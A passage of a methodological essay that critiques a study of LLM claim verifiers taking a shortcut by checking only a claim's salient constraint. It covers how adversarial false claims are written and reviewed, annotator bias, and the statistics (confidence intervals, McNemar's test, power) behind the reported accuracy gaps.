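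A verifier that checks only the salient constraint can get the same scores as the previous one. If it recognises support for that constraint in 81% of true claims and accepts a contradicted one 10% of the time, it will accept 81% of the true claims and reject 90% of the false ones.

Sorting the true claims by number of constraints would distinguish the two verifiers. The careful verifier would do worse with each added constraint, while the one that checks only the salient constraint would stay at 81% as long as that constraint was equally easy to check. Liu and colleagues don't report this comparison. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on SciVer fell as claims required more pieces of evidence, but they combined true and false claims, and a single difficult constraint can require several pieces of evidence.

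Prompt wording can produce the same pattern. Wang and colleagues instructed the models they tested to be "skeptical and cautious" and to treat a claim as incorrect if evidence was missing or ambiguous. A model that follows this instruction will reject more claims of both kinds, however many constraints it checks. Liu and colleagues used a more neutral prompt, so this instruction can't explain their result, although a model may tend to reject claims without being instructed to.

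### The reasoning that benchmarks call for

Rao and Callison-Burch examined a different set of benchmarks and asked what kind of reasoning their claims call for. Both also worked on the study by Liu and colleagues, so this isn't an independent check. Their material was LLM-AggreFact, which combines nine datasets of claims from news, dialogue and other sources. They had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning and give a verdict on about 30,400 claims, and kept the 24,100 reasoning traces whose verdict matched the dataset's label. After reading 1,000 of these, they distinguished six patterns:

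- direct matching, where the model quotes or paraphrases a passage that states or contradicts the claim
- implication, where the passage supports the claim without stating it
- absence, where the model notes that the document lacks the information
- synthesis of evidence from several sentences or sections
- mismatch of scope, where the claim is broader or narrower than the document
- stepwise checking of a claim that describes a procedure or sequence

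Direct matching was by far the most common. Stepwise checking was rare in every dataset, with a high of about 0.9% of traces in RAGTruth. The datasets otherwise differed widely. Synthesis appeared in roughly half of the traces for AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, and absence ranged from under 1% there to over 70% in FactCheck-GPT.

These results suggest that a verifier can score well on much of LLM-AggreFact by finding one relevant passage. They don't show that it could ignore part of the claim and still score well, since a single passage may be enough to check several constraints. For example, the claim used to illustrate stepwise checking is a line from a recipe, and one sentence in the document confirms almost every ingredient.

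The larger problem is that a trace records how GPT-4o-mini justified its verdict, which may differ from the reasoning needed to verify the claim. If GPT-4o-mini takes the shortcut itself, its traces will show direct matching even where a careful reader would have combined several passages. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that another model might produce different traces.

Discarding the roughly 21% of claims on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label makes this worse. Some of those labels may have been wrong, but many of the discarded claims probably needed more reasoning than GPT-4o-mini could manage. In the extreme case, if all of them needed stepwise checking, such claims would make up over 20% of the whole collection. The counts are also unclear. The study reports 27,988 instances of direct matching in 24,100 traces, although the annotators were supposed to choose one primary pattern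 for each trace they read. It also doesn't explain how the labels were extended beyond the 1,000 traces.

Rao and Callison-Burch then used the traces to train a small verifier, based on Google's Gemma 3 and with one billion parameters, and classified its errors on three kinds of claims. The scientific claims came from SciFact, which pairs claims with the abstracts of research papers.

| Claims | Most common error | Next most common | Percentage of |
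|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | Lexical overlap bias, 5.3% | Insufficient aggregation, 4.6% | All examples |
| SciFact | Overcautiousness, 41.4% | Confusion over negation or time, 32.8% | Errors |
| School mathematics | Arithmetic, 43.2% | Overcautiousness, 25.0% | Errors |

The percentages in the first row are calculated from a different base than the others, so only the order of the errors is comparable. A model this small may also fail in ways that larger ones don't. Lexical overlap bias means accepting a claim because it shares words with the document, and insufficient aggregation means failing to combine information from several sentences. Both resemble the shortcut, but neither is quite the same, since a verifier misled by shared words could accept a claim whose salient constraint is false.

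Overcautiousness is the opposite mistake, in which the verifier requires explicit evidence for every component of a claim and rejects the claim even when the document supports most of them. In the published example, it rejected a true claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the abstract didn't mention the number of genomes, even though the number is part of the project's name. But the definition would also cover a verifier that rejects a claim because one real condition lacks support, which the closed-world rule requires. If a benchmark labels such a claim as supported, a verifier can raise its score by skipping the condition.

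## Writing and validating test claims that expose the shortcut

Nobody has counted how many false claims in published benchmarks are wrong only outside the main assertion. A tester who needs such claims will usually have to write them and then show that each one is false in the intended place.

### The condition a test claim must meet

Liu and colleagues set two requirements for such a compositionally infeasible claim:

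$$\exists e \in E \text{ such that } e \models c^*, \quad \text{and} \quad \exists c_j \neq c^*,\ \exists S_2 \subseteq E \text{ such that } \bigwedge_{e \in S_2} e \models \neg c_j$$

In words, a single piece of evidence entails the salient constraint $c^*$, and a set of one or more pieces, $S_2$, entails that another constraint is false. Despite the name, a claim can therefore be compositionally infeasible even if one line of the evidence refutes it.

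By Proposition 2, the shortcut accepts every such claim and full checking rejects it. The shortcut looks only for a piece of evidence that entails $c^*$, and the first requirement guarantees that there is one. A full checker also checks $c_j$, finds that the evidence contradicts it, and rejects the claim. The proof also requires the evidence to be consistent. Otherwise the evidence could entail both $c_j$ and its negation, and the closed-world rule, which looks only for support, could accept the claim.

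The proposition follows almost directly from the definitions, so everything depends on whether an actual test claim meets both requirements.

### From a true claim to a false one

Liu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write their claims in two steps. In the first step, the model receives a true claim from a benchmark, with its evidence, and writes a "reasoning graph". This is a set of short true statements, called nodes, in three layers:

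- five observations, which a reader can find in the evidence without arithmetic, comparison or inference
- three context nodes, each of which describes how at least two observations fit together
- three interpretation nodes, each of which draws a conclusion from at least two context nodes

In the second step, the model picks exactly one context or interpretation node and makes it false with as small a change as possible, leaving the observations as they are. For a clinical trial, the change might be to widen the population or drop a qualifier. For a table, it might be to average the wrong rows or treat a blank as zero, and for a chart, to ignore the boundary between two panels. The model then explains in a sentence or two how the corrupted node leads to a false conclusion, and writes that conclusion as a new claim. The new claim must use the same observations as the true one and must not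 mention the evidence against it.

The prompt ends with a list of things to check. The claim must be:

1. plausible in light of the evidence for the original claim
2. impossible to refute from a single observation or sentence
3. possible to refute only by combining several pieces of evidence
4. free of new entities, new values and outside knowledge
5. neither obviously false nor ambiguous to a careful reader

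If a claim fails any of these, the model must revise it. The prompt also forbids altered numbers, swapped labels and causal claims. (Liu and colleagues nevertheless list "occasional causal or categorical overreach" among the errors in their table claims, so the model evidently didn't always comply.)

The method is a reasonable way to build false claims from true facts. Its weakness is that the graph describes the evidence, and no step identifies the new claim's salient constraint. A corrupted interpretation can easily become the new claim's main assertion, and a verifier that takes the shortcut would then check the false part.

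### Three published examples

In the breast cancer trial, the five observations are the five eligibility criteria. One context node combines two of them into the statement that only Japanese women with primary invasive breast cancer are eligible. In the corrupted node, women with that disease are eligible regardless of nationality, which leads to the false claim about women of any geographic or ethnic background.

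This claim meets the formal condition, since the criteria support the disease and the tumour size and contradict the rest. But one line, "only Japanese women are eligible", refutes it, so it fails the second and third items on the generator's own list, and the person who reviewed it let it through. It also conflicts with an observation, although the construction is supposed to preserve support from every observation. Liu and colleagues argue that because this support is preserved, the relevant facts are as easy to find as they are for standard negatives. They don't show that this holds here, where a verifier has to find a different line from the ones that support the main assertion.

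The table example comes from a paper on models that answer questions about images. Such a model gives each region of an image a weight. The usual function for this, softmax, gives some weight to every region, while sparsemax can give irrelevant regions none. Martins, Niculae and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention*, introduced TVmax, which also encourages the model to select neighbouring regions together. The table that Liu and colleagues used compares eight configurations. Some use the whole image, some use boxes around detected objects, and some use both. These are the scores on one of its two test sets:

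| Function | Input | Yes/no questions | Number questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| softmax | image | 83.55 | 42.68 | 65.97 |
| sparsemax | image | 83.33 | 42.99 | 65.94 |
| soft-TVmax | image | 83.63 | 43.24 | 66.11 |
| sparse-TVmax | image | 83.66 | 43.18 | 66.17 |
| softmax | boxes | 85.56 | 49.54 | 69.04 |
| sparsemax | boxes | 85.80 | 50.18 | 69.19 |
| softmax | both | 85.58 | 50.42 | 69.17 |
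| sparse-TVmax | both | 85.72 | 50.66 | 69.28 |

The true claim is that the model with TVmax has the highest accuracy, which makes TVmax features a better complement to boxes. In the original interpretation node, one TVmax configuration does best among those listed. In the corrupted node, TVmax configurations "consistently achieve the highest accuracy across all attention settings".

Whether that statement is false depends on how one reads it. A TVmax configuration has the best score in every column with the image alone and with both inputs, so the statement is true of those settings. The table has no TVmax row for boxes alone, so a reader could call the statement unsupported for that setting, or false because sparsemax leads there. If the statement means that *every* TVmax configuration comes first, soft-TVmax's score of 66.11 contradicts it. Liu and colleagues call the result an "unsupported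 generalization", but their formal condition requires a contradiction. They print only the corrupted node for this example and not the final claim, whose wording might have settled which reading is right.

Checking this label also requires the right table, because Martins and colleagues report different results in another version of the paper, where the best overall score is 70.70.

The chart example has a similar problem. The chart plots the accuracy of a model and a baseline at nine noise levels, and the true claim is that the model leads by about 0.15 at level 3. The corrupted node generalizes this lead to most of the chart. The resulting claim is that the model keeps a substantial and consistent advantage across the range, similar to the gap at level 3, and so outperforms the baseline at most levels.

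All five observations concern the legend, the axes or the two points at level 3. One context node contains the correct caveat that a reading at level 3 doesn't establish the same relation elsewhere. But the verifier has the whole chart and can check the other eight levels. The claim is true unless the lead shrinks or disappears at most of them, in which case the graph should record the points that contradict the claim.

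The salient constraint of this claim is also doubtful. The main assertion is now the generalisation, and the supported fact, the gap at level 3, appears only in a comparison. A verifier that checked only the main assertion might still reject the claim. A better test claim would keep the lead at level 3 as its main assertion and add a false statement about the lead at another named level.

So only one of the three illustrations, the trial claim, clearly meets the formal condition, and it breaks the generator's rules. These three may not be typical of the whole set, but authors seldom illustrate a method with their worst claims.

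### Where the error is and how much evidence refutes it

The trial claim shows that two properties can come apart. An error may be in a less prominent part of the claim, and it may take several pieces of evidence to refute. Four false claims about the TVmax table cover the combinations:

| Claim | Part that is false | Cells needed to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| With both inputs, sparse-TVmax scores 68.28 overall and 50.66 on number questions. | Main assertion | One |
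| Adding boxes to the image raises the overall score of sparse-TVmax by more than 4 points and its score on number questions to 50.66. | Main assertion | Two |
| With both inputs, sparse-TVmax scores 69.28 overall and 51.66 on number questions. | Addition | One |
| With both inputs, sparse-TVmax scores 69.28 overall and leads softmax by more than it does with the image alone. | Addition | Four |

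The second claim is false because the gain is 3.11 points. The last is false because the lead over softmax is 0.11 points with both inputs and 0.20 with the image alone.

A verifier that rejects the 68.28 claim but accepts the 51.66 claim has probably skipped the addition, since each takes one cell to refute. If it rejects both but accepts the claim about the lead over softmax, it may have read the whole claim and failed at the comparison. A tester who compares only the first row with the last changes both the position of the error and the amount of reasoning, and can't tell which caused a drop in accuracy. Testers should therefore label each claim with both properties, neither of which Liu and colleagues report for their individual claims.

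Research on multi-step questions offers a way to assign the second label. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) defines "disconnected reasoning", in which a model uses two parts of the supporting facts separately, without connecting them. Its test considers every way of splitting the facts in two. For a false claim, it is enough to check whether any single piece of evidence refutes the claim on its own. If one does, the claim doesn't need composition, even if its author meant it to. This check would have shown that the trial claim didn't need composition.

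*MuSiQue* (2021) sets a stricter standard, requiring each step of a question to depend on the answers to earlier ones. Claims can meet this standard too, such as the false claim that the configuration with the best overall score also has the best yes/no score. To check it, a reader must first find the configuration with the best overall score, sparse-TVmax with both inputs, and then compare its yes/no score of 85.72 with the 85.80 that sparsemax gets from boxes.

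The label counts pieces of evidence and doesn't measure difficulty. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, the claim is that water boils at 100°C, and the document gives the temperature as 212°F. That one sentence is enough evidence, but a verifier with seven billion parameters wrongly rejected the claim because checking it also requires converting the units.

### Who decides that a claim is false

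After generation, one of the authors reviewed every claim and dropped about 15% of them:

| Source | Generated | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI4CT | 242 | 203 | 83.9% |
| SCITAB | 230 | 200 | 87.0% |
| SciVer | 213 | 180 | 84.5% |

Most rejected claims were ambiguous because they added an interpretation, an outside assumption or a broad statistical conclusion. A smaller number were compatible with the source, usually because a claim meant to overgeneralise was in fact true.

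The reviewer saw the evidence, the reasoning graph, the corrupted node and the final claim, and so knew where the error was supposed to be. Liu and colleagues justify using a single reviewer by arguing that deciding whether a claim is clearly false given the document leaves little room for judgement. The table and chart examples and other work on the same task suggest that it leaves more room than they claim.

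In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 claims from 14 published collections. They used language models to pick out 344 doubtful claims and gave each to two annotators, who at first agreed on only 52.4% of them. After a second round, the researchers judged 159 claims ambiguous and 117 mislabelled, or 9.1% and 6.7% of all the claims. When they corrected or removed these, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine verifiers. Initial agreement would be higher on a random sample, since these claims were chosen for being doubtful. The 9.1% and 6.7% are minimums, because nobody inspected the other 1,405 claims by hand.

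Errors of this size can distort a test of the shortcut. If 10 of 200 claims labeled false are actually true, a perfect verifier will accept those 10, score 95%, and seem slightly weak on compositional claims.

A reviewer who knows the intended answer may accept it even when it is wrong. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) planted errors in figures for greenhouse gas emissions and asked 2,784 people to check them, presenting the figures as ones an AI system had extracted from company tables. Participants caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of the values taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the rules to spot. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how much better people would have done without them. It does show that reviewers tend to miss conceptual errors, and an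 error in a suggestion like "this claim is false because this node is corrupted" would be conceptual. The author who reviewed the test claims did reject about one in seven, so they weren't approving every claim automatically.

A second reviewer with the same information would help less than it seems. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality when annotators have seen the same suggestion. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) cites an early example where people who corrected a program's grammatical labels agreed more often than people who labeled from scratch.

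*Dead text or binding clause?* (2026), a study of whether models keep to instructions given earlier in a conversation, describes a rating protocol that a small team could copy. One of the two raters was an author and the other was an outsider. They didn't discuss their judgements while rating and couldn't see the automatic detector's results. The researchers set the rules for settling disagreements before the rating began.

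Two people would each receive only the test claim and its evidence, and decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. They would also mark the constraint that fails and the lines that show it. They could note which part of the claim they would check first, which would provide the independent measure of salience that Liu and colleagues lack. The test set should mix true claims with false ones, because if all 200 claims were false, the raters could agree perfectly by marking every claim false without reading it.

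Even the existing review may not have affected the published results. Of the eight accuracies for commercial models on the compositional SciVer claims, four (50.7%, 63.4%, 83.1% and 85.9%) are impossible with the 180 claims that passed review but possible with the 213 generated. For example, 135 of 213 is 63.4%, while the nearest possible value with 180 claims is 63.3%. Liu and colleagues may have tested the models on all 213 claims, including the 33 that their reviewer had rejected. But two of the other scores fit neither total, so this explanation is uncertain.

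### Two controls with 50 claims each

Accuracy could drop on the new claims for reasons other than the position of the error. For example, compositional claims tend to be longer. To test whether such differences matter, Liu and colleagues rewrote 50 standard negatives from each benchmark in a longer, more formal style, keeping the assertion and the error the same. Accuracy stayed close to that on the originals in all three domains, and they conclude that surface form doesn't explain the gap.

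The other control concerns authorship. GPT-5-mini wrote the false claims and was also one of the verifiers, so it might have had an advantage with its own style. Liu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash rephrase 50 of the false claims in each domain and tested both models on both versions. The table gives the percentage of false claims that each model rejected:

| Domain | Verifier | Original wording | Rephrased by Gemini | Change, in claims |
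|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI4CT | GPT-5-mini | 86 | 86 | 0 |
| NLI4CT | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 76 | 76 | 0 |
| SCITAB | GPT-5-mini | 82 | 74 | −4 |
| SCITAB | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 70 | 72 | +1 |
| SciVer | GPT-5-mini | 66 | 78 | +6 |
| SciVer | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 70 | 66 | −2 |

They reason that a model biased towards its own style would score higher on the original wording, and since GPT-5-mini did so in only one domain, they rule out a systematic bias. But all the test claims are false, so a model that trusted its own style would accept more of them and score lower on the originals. GPT-5-mini did this on SciVer, where its score changed more than any other in the table. Its scores changed in opposite directions in the two domains, however, so the results don't establish a bias of either kind. Because Gemini did the rephrasing, the new wording might also favour or handicap the other verifier.

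Samples of 50 claims are too small to rule out moderate effects. When a verifier judges two versions of the same claims, only the claims on which its verdict changes provide evidence about the difference. If five verdicts change, all in the same direction, the probability of a result that one-sided by chance is $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or about 6%. With six, it is about 3%. In a sample of 50, a difference must therefore be at least 12 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, and a difference of exactly 12 points is significant only if no verdict changes the other way. Of the 24 gaps that Liu and colleagues report for commercial models, 17 are smaller than 12 points.

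The smallest difference that a test has a good chance of detecting is

$$\delta = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of claims and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two results on each claim. *MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks, uses this formula with a 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detection, which makes the sum in brackets about 2.8. If 15% of verdicts change between versions, $\sigma$ is about 0.39, and 50 claims can reliably reveal only a difference of 15 points or more.

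If the two versions instead get equal scores, the same assumption gives a 95% interval of about ±11 points. Longer wording is then unlikely to explain the largest gaps, which exceed 20 points, but it could still explain a gap of 5. If length has the same effect in all three domains, pooling them would narrow the interval to about ±6 points.

*It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) handles the same limitation more cautiously. With 50 items in each condition, it could detect only differences in human agreement of about 0.15 or more, so it reports a shift of about 0.08 as unresolved rather than as proof that nothing changed.

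The length control adds words to a claim but no constraints, so even a larger sample couldn't rule out that verifiers make more mistakes when there is more to check, regardless of where the error is. To test this, one could add true constraints to the standard negatives until they have as many constraints as the compositional claims.

### A checklist for one's own set

1. Write each group of claims from the same evidence, and store that evidence with them. A group should contain at least a true claim, a claim with a false main assertion and a claim with a false addition. Besides the accuracy on single claims, record how often the verifier gets the whole group right. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) calls this contrast consistency. A verifier that tosses a coin gets half of the claims right but only one group of three in eight.

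2. Give every false claim a true partner with the same form, length and number of constraints. For the claim that sparse-TVmax leads softmax by more with both inputs than with the image alone, the partner has "less" in place of "more". The trial example lacks such a partner, because its two claims differ in logical form. Liu and colleagues do report that models accepted "compositionally feasible" claims more often than ordinary true ones, but they don't describe how they made them. If that result holds, part of the drop on the false claims may be a general readiness to accept claims of this style.

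3. Include constraints that the evidence doesn't mention, and score them separately from contradicted ones. "Sparse-TVmax scores 69.28 overall with both inputs and takes a day to train" is an example. Decide the expected verdict in advance, since it depends on the acceptance rule. Some systems have a third response. The one in *FinVerify* (2026), which checks the work of financial agents, rejects a claim only on a proven violation and abstains if it can't complete a required check.

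4. Put the false constraint first in some claims and last in others, so that position in the sentence doesn't stand in for salience.

5. Label each false claim for the part that is false and for the number of pieces of evidence needed to refute it. Have two people who don't know the intended answer confirm both labels.

6. Use a writer, human or machine, that isn't among the verifiers under test.

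7. Choose the number of claims from the smallest difference that would matter. If 15% of verdicts change between versions, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 120 claims and a 5-point difference about 470. Asking the verifier several times about each claim also helps if its answers vary. In an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), ten answers per question instead of one reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

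## Running the test and measuring the gap

With the claims ready, the test itself is simple. The tester gives the verifier each claim with its evidence, records the verdict, and compares the verifier's accuracy on standard negatives with its accuracy on compositionally infeasible claims, also called adversarial negatives. If $a_S$ and $a_A$ are the shares of each that the verifier rejects, the over-acceptance gap is

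$$G = a_S - a_A$$

### The main experiment

Liu and colleagues tested eight commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, along with Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They used about 200 each of true claims, standard negatives and adversarial negatives for each of the three benchmarks. They prompted the models to use the evidence to decide whether the claim was supported, and to return a verdict with a brief reason. The prompt didn't specify what to do about missing information.

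Here are the results for four of the commercial models. Accuracy is the percentage of false claims the model rejected. Liu and colleagues don't report an interval for each gap, so the last column adds 95% intervals calculated from their accuracies.

| Benchmark | Model | Standard negatives | Adversarial negatives | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI4CT | GPT-5.4 | 94.1 | 88.7 | 5.4 ± 5.4 |
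| NLI4CT | o4-mini | 91.1 | 76.8 | 14.2 ± 7.0 |
| NLI4CT | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6 | 73.9 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| NLI4CT | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 | 86.2 | 5.4 ± 6.1 |
| SCITAB | GPT-5.4 | 93.0 | 91.0 | 2.0 ± 5.3 |
| SCITAB | o4-mini | 88.0 | 77.0 | 11.0 ± 7.4 |
| SCITAB | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 89.0 | 74.0 | 15.0 ± 7.5 |
| SCITAB | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 3.0 ± 5.6 |
| SciVer | GPT-5.4 | 92.5 | 87.7 | 4.8 ± 5.7 |
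| SciVer | o4-mini | 87.8 | 63.4 | 24.4 ± 7.8 |
| SciVer | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 87.3 | 60.6 | 26.7 ± 7.9 |
| SciVer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.8 | 83.1 | 11.7 ± 5.8 |

All eight models did worse on the adversarial negatives in all three domains, by 10.2 points on average, but the gap varied widely between models. On the SciVer charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash accepted about 39% of the adversarial negatives and GPT-5.4 about 12%.

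The paper's text describes these results incorrectly in two places. It gives the range of gaps on NLI4CT as 3.0 to 12.7 points, but the range in the paper's table is 5.4 to 14.2. It also describes the drops on SCITAB as larger than those on NLI4CT. This is true of Gemini 3.0 Flash, the paper's example, but five of the eight models dropped less on SCITAB, and the average gap there was 8.2 points, compared with 8.9 on NLI4CT. Only SciVer had a clearly larger average gap, at 13.4 points.

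Someone who chose a verifier by its ordinary benchmark score could easily pick one with a large gap. On SciVer, the four models with the highest F1, a score that combines performance on true and false claims, had an average gap of 19.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the four with the lowest F1. Models that accept claims more readily do better on true claims, which raises their F1, but they also tend to accept more adversarial negatives.

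The gap can also mislead when reported on its own. GPT-4o-mini's gap on SciVer was 8.4 points, smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 11.7, but GPT-4o-mini accepted nearly half of the adversarial negatives, while Sonnet accepted about a sixth. GPT-4o-mini's gap was small because it also accepted 41% of the standard negatives. A verifier that accepted every claim, or rejected every claim, would have no gap. A tester should therefore publish accuracy on true claims, standard negatives and adversarial negatives, and treat the gap as a summary of the last two.

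### How much could be chance

If the two sets of false claims are independent samples of $n_S$ and $n_A$ claims, an approximate 95% interval for the gap is

$$(a_S - a_A) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a_S(1-a_S)}{n_S} + \frac{a_A(1-a_A)}{n_A}}$$

For GPT-5.4 on SCITAB, with 200 claims of each kind, this gives a gap of 2.0 ± 5.3 points. The true gap could be 7 points, or the model could be slightly better on the adversarial negatives. For Gemini 3.0 Flash on SciVer, the gap is 26.7 ± 7.9 points, so it is almost certainly large on these claims.

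Liu and colleagues state that the gaps exceed the sampling uncertainty, which they give as ±3% for 200 claims. That is roughly one standard error for the difference between two accuracies near 90%, and a 95% interval is about twice as wide. Three gaps on SCITAB don't exceed even the ±3%: GPT-5.4's is smaller, and the two Claude models' are 3.0 points each. The 95% intervals exclude zero for 16 of the 24 gaps, two of them barely.

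These intervals use the normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. The choice of method makes little difference here. For GPT-5.4 on SCITAB, the interval for the difference is −3.3 to 7.3 points with the normal approximation and −3.5 to 7.5 when built from Wilson intervals, which are more reliable in small samples and near 0% or 100%.

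A larger worry is that several claims may concern the same table or trial. A verifier that misreads a table will probably get every claim about it wrong, so two claims about one table provide less information than two claims about different tables. If every table had two claims and the correlation between their errors was 0.3, the standard error would be about 14% larger, enough for the confidence intervals around the two marginal gaps to include zero.

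All the commercial models ran at temperature 1, so their answers can vary between runs. According to *evalci* (2026), two evaluations of the same model under such sampling can differ by more than the published difference between two models. The intervals above account for this variation if each model judged each claim once, because the formula treats each verdict as a random draw. They don't account for running the test several times and reporting the most striking run.

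All 24 gaps are positive, including the eight unresolved ones, but this is weaker evidence than 24 independent results would be. All eight models judged the same claims, so if a domain's standard negatives happened to be unusually easy, every model would show a gap there. If the results were independent and each gap were equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability that all 24 would be positive would be $(1/2)^{24}$, or about one in 17 million. In the extreme case, the 24 results amount to three, one for each domain, and three positive results would occur by chance one time in eight.

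The intervals for the average gaps exclude zero in all three domains, even in the worst case, where sampling error affects all eight models in a domain identically and averaging over them doesn't reduce it. In that case, the average gaps are 8.9 ± 6.6 points on NLI4CT, 8.2 ± 6.7 on SCITAB and 13.4 ± 7.2 on SciVer. Averaging a single model's gaps over the three domains does reduce sampling error, because the domains use different claims. GPT-5.4 has the smallest gaps, and its interval includes zero in each domain, but its average gap is 4.1 ± 3.2 points. So even this model probably has a real gap, though the data can barely distinguish a gap of 1 point from one of 7.

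### Pairing the false claims

Detecting a 2-point gap at GPT-5.4's level of accuracy, with an 80% chance of success, would take about 2,900 claims of each kind. Pairing the claims can reduce this number. The tester writes one standard negative and one adversarial negative from the same evidence, so that a hard table or a badly written trial report affects both.

McNemar's test, like the comparison of reworded claims, uses only the pairs on which the verifier's two verdicts differ. Let $b$ be the number of pairs where it rejects the standard negative but accepts the adversarial one, and $c$ the number where it does the reverse. If the verifier is equally accurate on both kinds of negative, each of these $b + c$ pairs is equally likely to count toward $b$ or $c$.

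GPT-5.4's results on NLI4CT correspond to 12 errors on standard negatives and 23 on adversarial ones. If these came from about 200 pairs and no pair contained both errors, $b$ would be 23 and $c$ would be 12, and a split at least that uneven has a probability of about 0.09. If six pairs contained both errors, $b$ would be 17 and $c$ would be 6, and the probability would be about 0.035. The accuracies are the same in both cases, but the gap would be significant at the usual 5% level only in the second.

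Some gaps are too small for even a paired test to distinguish from chance. On SCITAB, GPT-5.4 made 14 errors on standard negatives and 18 on adversarial ones. Even if it also got the adversarial claim wrong in all 14 of those pairs, there would be only four pairs where it got exactly one claim right, and four fair coin tosses all land the same way with probability 0.125.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the number of items needed by paired and unpaired tests for 40 pairs of language models on an existing leaderboard. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired test, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. This ratio is approximately $1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of results. Those comparisons involved two models answering identical questions, whereas here one model judges two different claims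 about the same evidence, so the correlation may well be lower and the reduction smaller.

For small samples, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the "mid-p" form of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. In the example with 17 and 6 pairs, this lowers the p-value from 0.035 to 0.023. A tester should choose which version of the test to use before seeing the results.

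The test can also compare two verifiers on the same claims. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a cheap commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. The two disagreed about 75 claims. Jev was right on 41 of these and Astra on 34, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.49$). But Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, while Astra accepted only 28. Their overall accuracy was about the same because Jev made fewer errors on the supported claims. A single accuracy figure that combined the two kinds of false claim would also hide an over-acceptance gap.

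### The claims behind the SciVer scores

The largest gaps come from SciVer, where Liu and colleagues probably scored the models on all 213 generated claims instead of the 180 that the reviewer approved. This is an inference from rounded percentages. Four of the eight adversarial accuracies are possible with 213 claims but not with 180, and all 16 accuracies on SciVer's true claims and standard negatives are also possible with 213. On NLI4CT and SCITAB, the adversarial accuracies are consistent with the approved sets of 203 and 200 claims.

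If so, the test included the 33 rejected claims, some of which were ambiguous or true, so a verifier that accepted them may not have made a mistake. The largest possible effect would come from a verifier accepting all 33. Gemini 3.0 Flash's 60.6% corresponds to 129 rejections out of 213. If it accepted all of these 33 claims, it rejected 129 of the other 180, or about 72%, which is still well below its 87.3% on standard negatives. Under the same assumption, the gap for o4-mini would shrink from 24.4 to about 13 points.

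The other SciVer gaps are less certain. Under the same assumption, Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap would fall to less than a point, and the remaining five models would do better on the adversarial negatives than on the standard ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would have rejected 177 of the 180 good claims, or 98.3%.

That assumption is extreme, since it puts nearly all of Sonnet's 36 acceptances among the 33 bad claims. If models were twice as likely to accept a bad claim as a good one, accuracy on the good claims would be about 66% for Gemini 3.0 Flash and about 85% for Sonnet, and both would still have a clear gap. Rescoring the saved verdicts on the 180 approved claims would give the actual figures.

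### From a drop in accuracy to a shortcut

The drop is real for most of these models, at least on these claims. Liu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion in their Proposition 3, which states that a drop from standard to adversarial negatives shows that a model uses the shortcut by default, and that the absence of a drop is evidence that it checks the full claim. They present this as a consequence of Propositions 1 and 2, but it doesn't follow from them.

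By Propositions 1 and 2, the shortcut scores 100% on standard negatives and 0% on adversarial ones, while full checking scores 100% on both. So the shortcut causes a drop in score, but Proposition 3 holds only if nothing else causes one.

A verifier that used only the shortcut would accept every adversarial negative. The commercial models correctly rejected between 50.7% and 91.0% of them. Because each model contradicted the shortcut on more than half of these claims, it is hard to call the shortcut their default procedure.

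A weaker hypothesis is that a model sometimes takes the shortcut. Suppose it does so on a share $s$ of claims and checks everything on the rest, and that its full check is as accurate on adversarial negatives as on standard ones. It then rejects adversarial negatives only when it makes the full check:

$$a_A = (1 - s)\,a_S, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = 1 - \frac{a_A}{a_S}$$

For Gemini 3.0 Flash on SciVer, this gives $1 - 60.6/87.3$, or about 31%, the highest of the 24 estimates. For GPT-5.4 on SCITAB, it gives about 2%. The median is about 11%.

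These estimates could be too low, because a model that takes the shortcut may still reject an adversarial negative. It may fail to find support for the salient constraint even though the evidence contains it, or the claim may be badly constructed, with its error in the main assertion. If $u$ is the probability of rejection when the model takes the shortcut, the estimate becomes

$$s = \frac{a_S - a_A}{a_S - u}$$

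Gemini 3.0 Flash wrongly rejected 24.4% of SciVer's true claims. Setting $u$ to that rate raises the model's estimated use of the shortcut from 31% to 42%. If half of the adversarial negatives had their error in the main assertion, and the model caught those errors as often as it does in standard negatives, $u$ would be about 44% and the estimate 61%. For GPT-5.4 on SCITAB, the same two changes raise the estimate to only about 3% and 4%, respectively.

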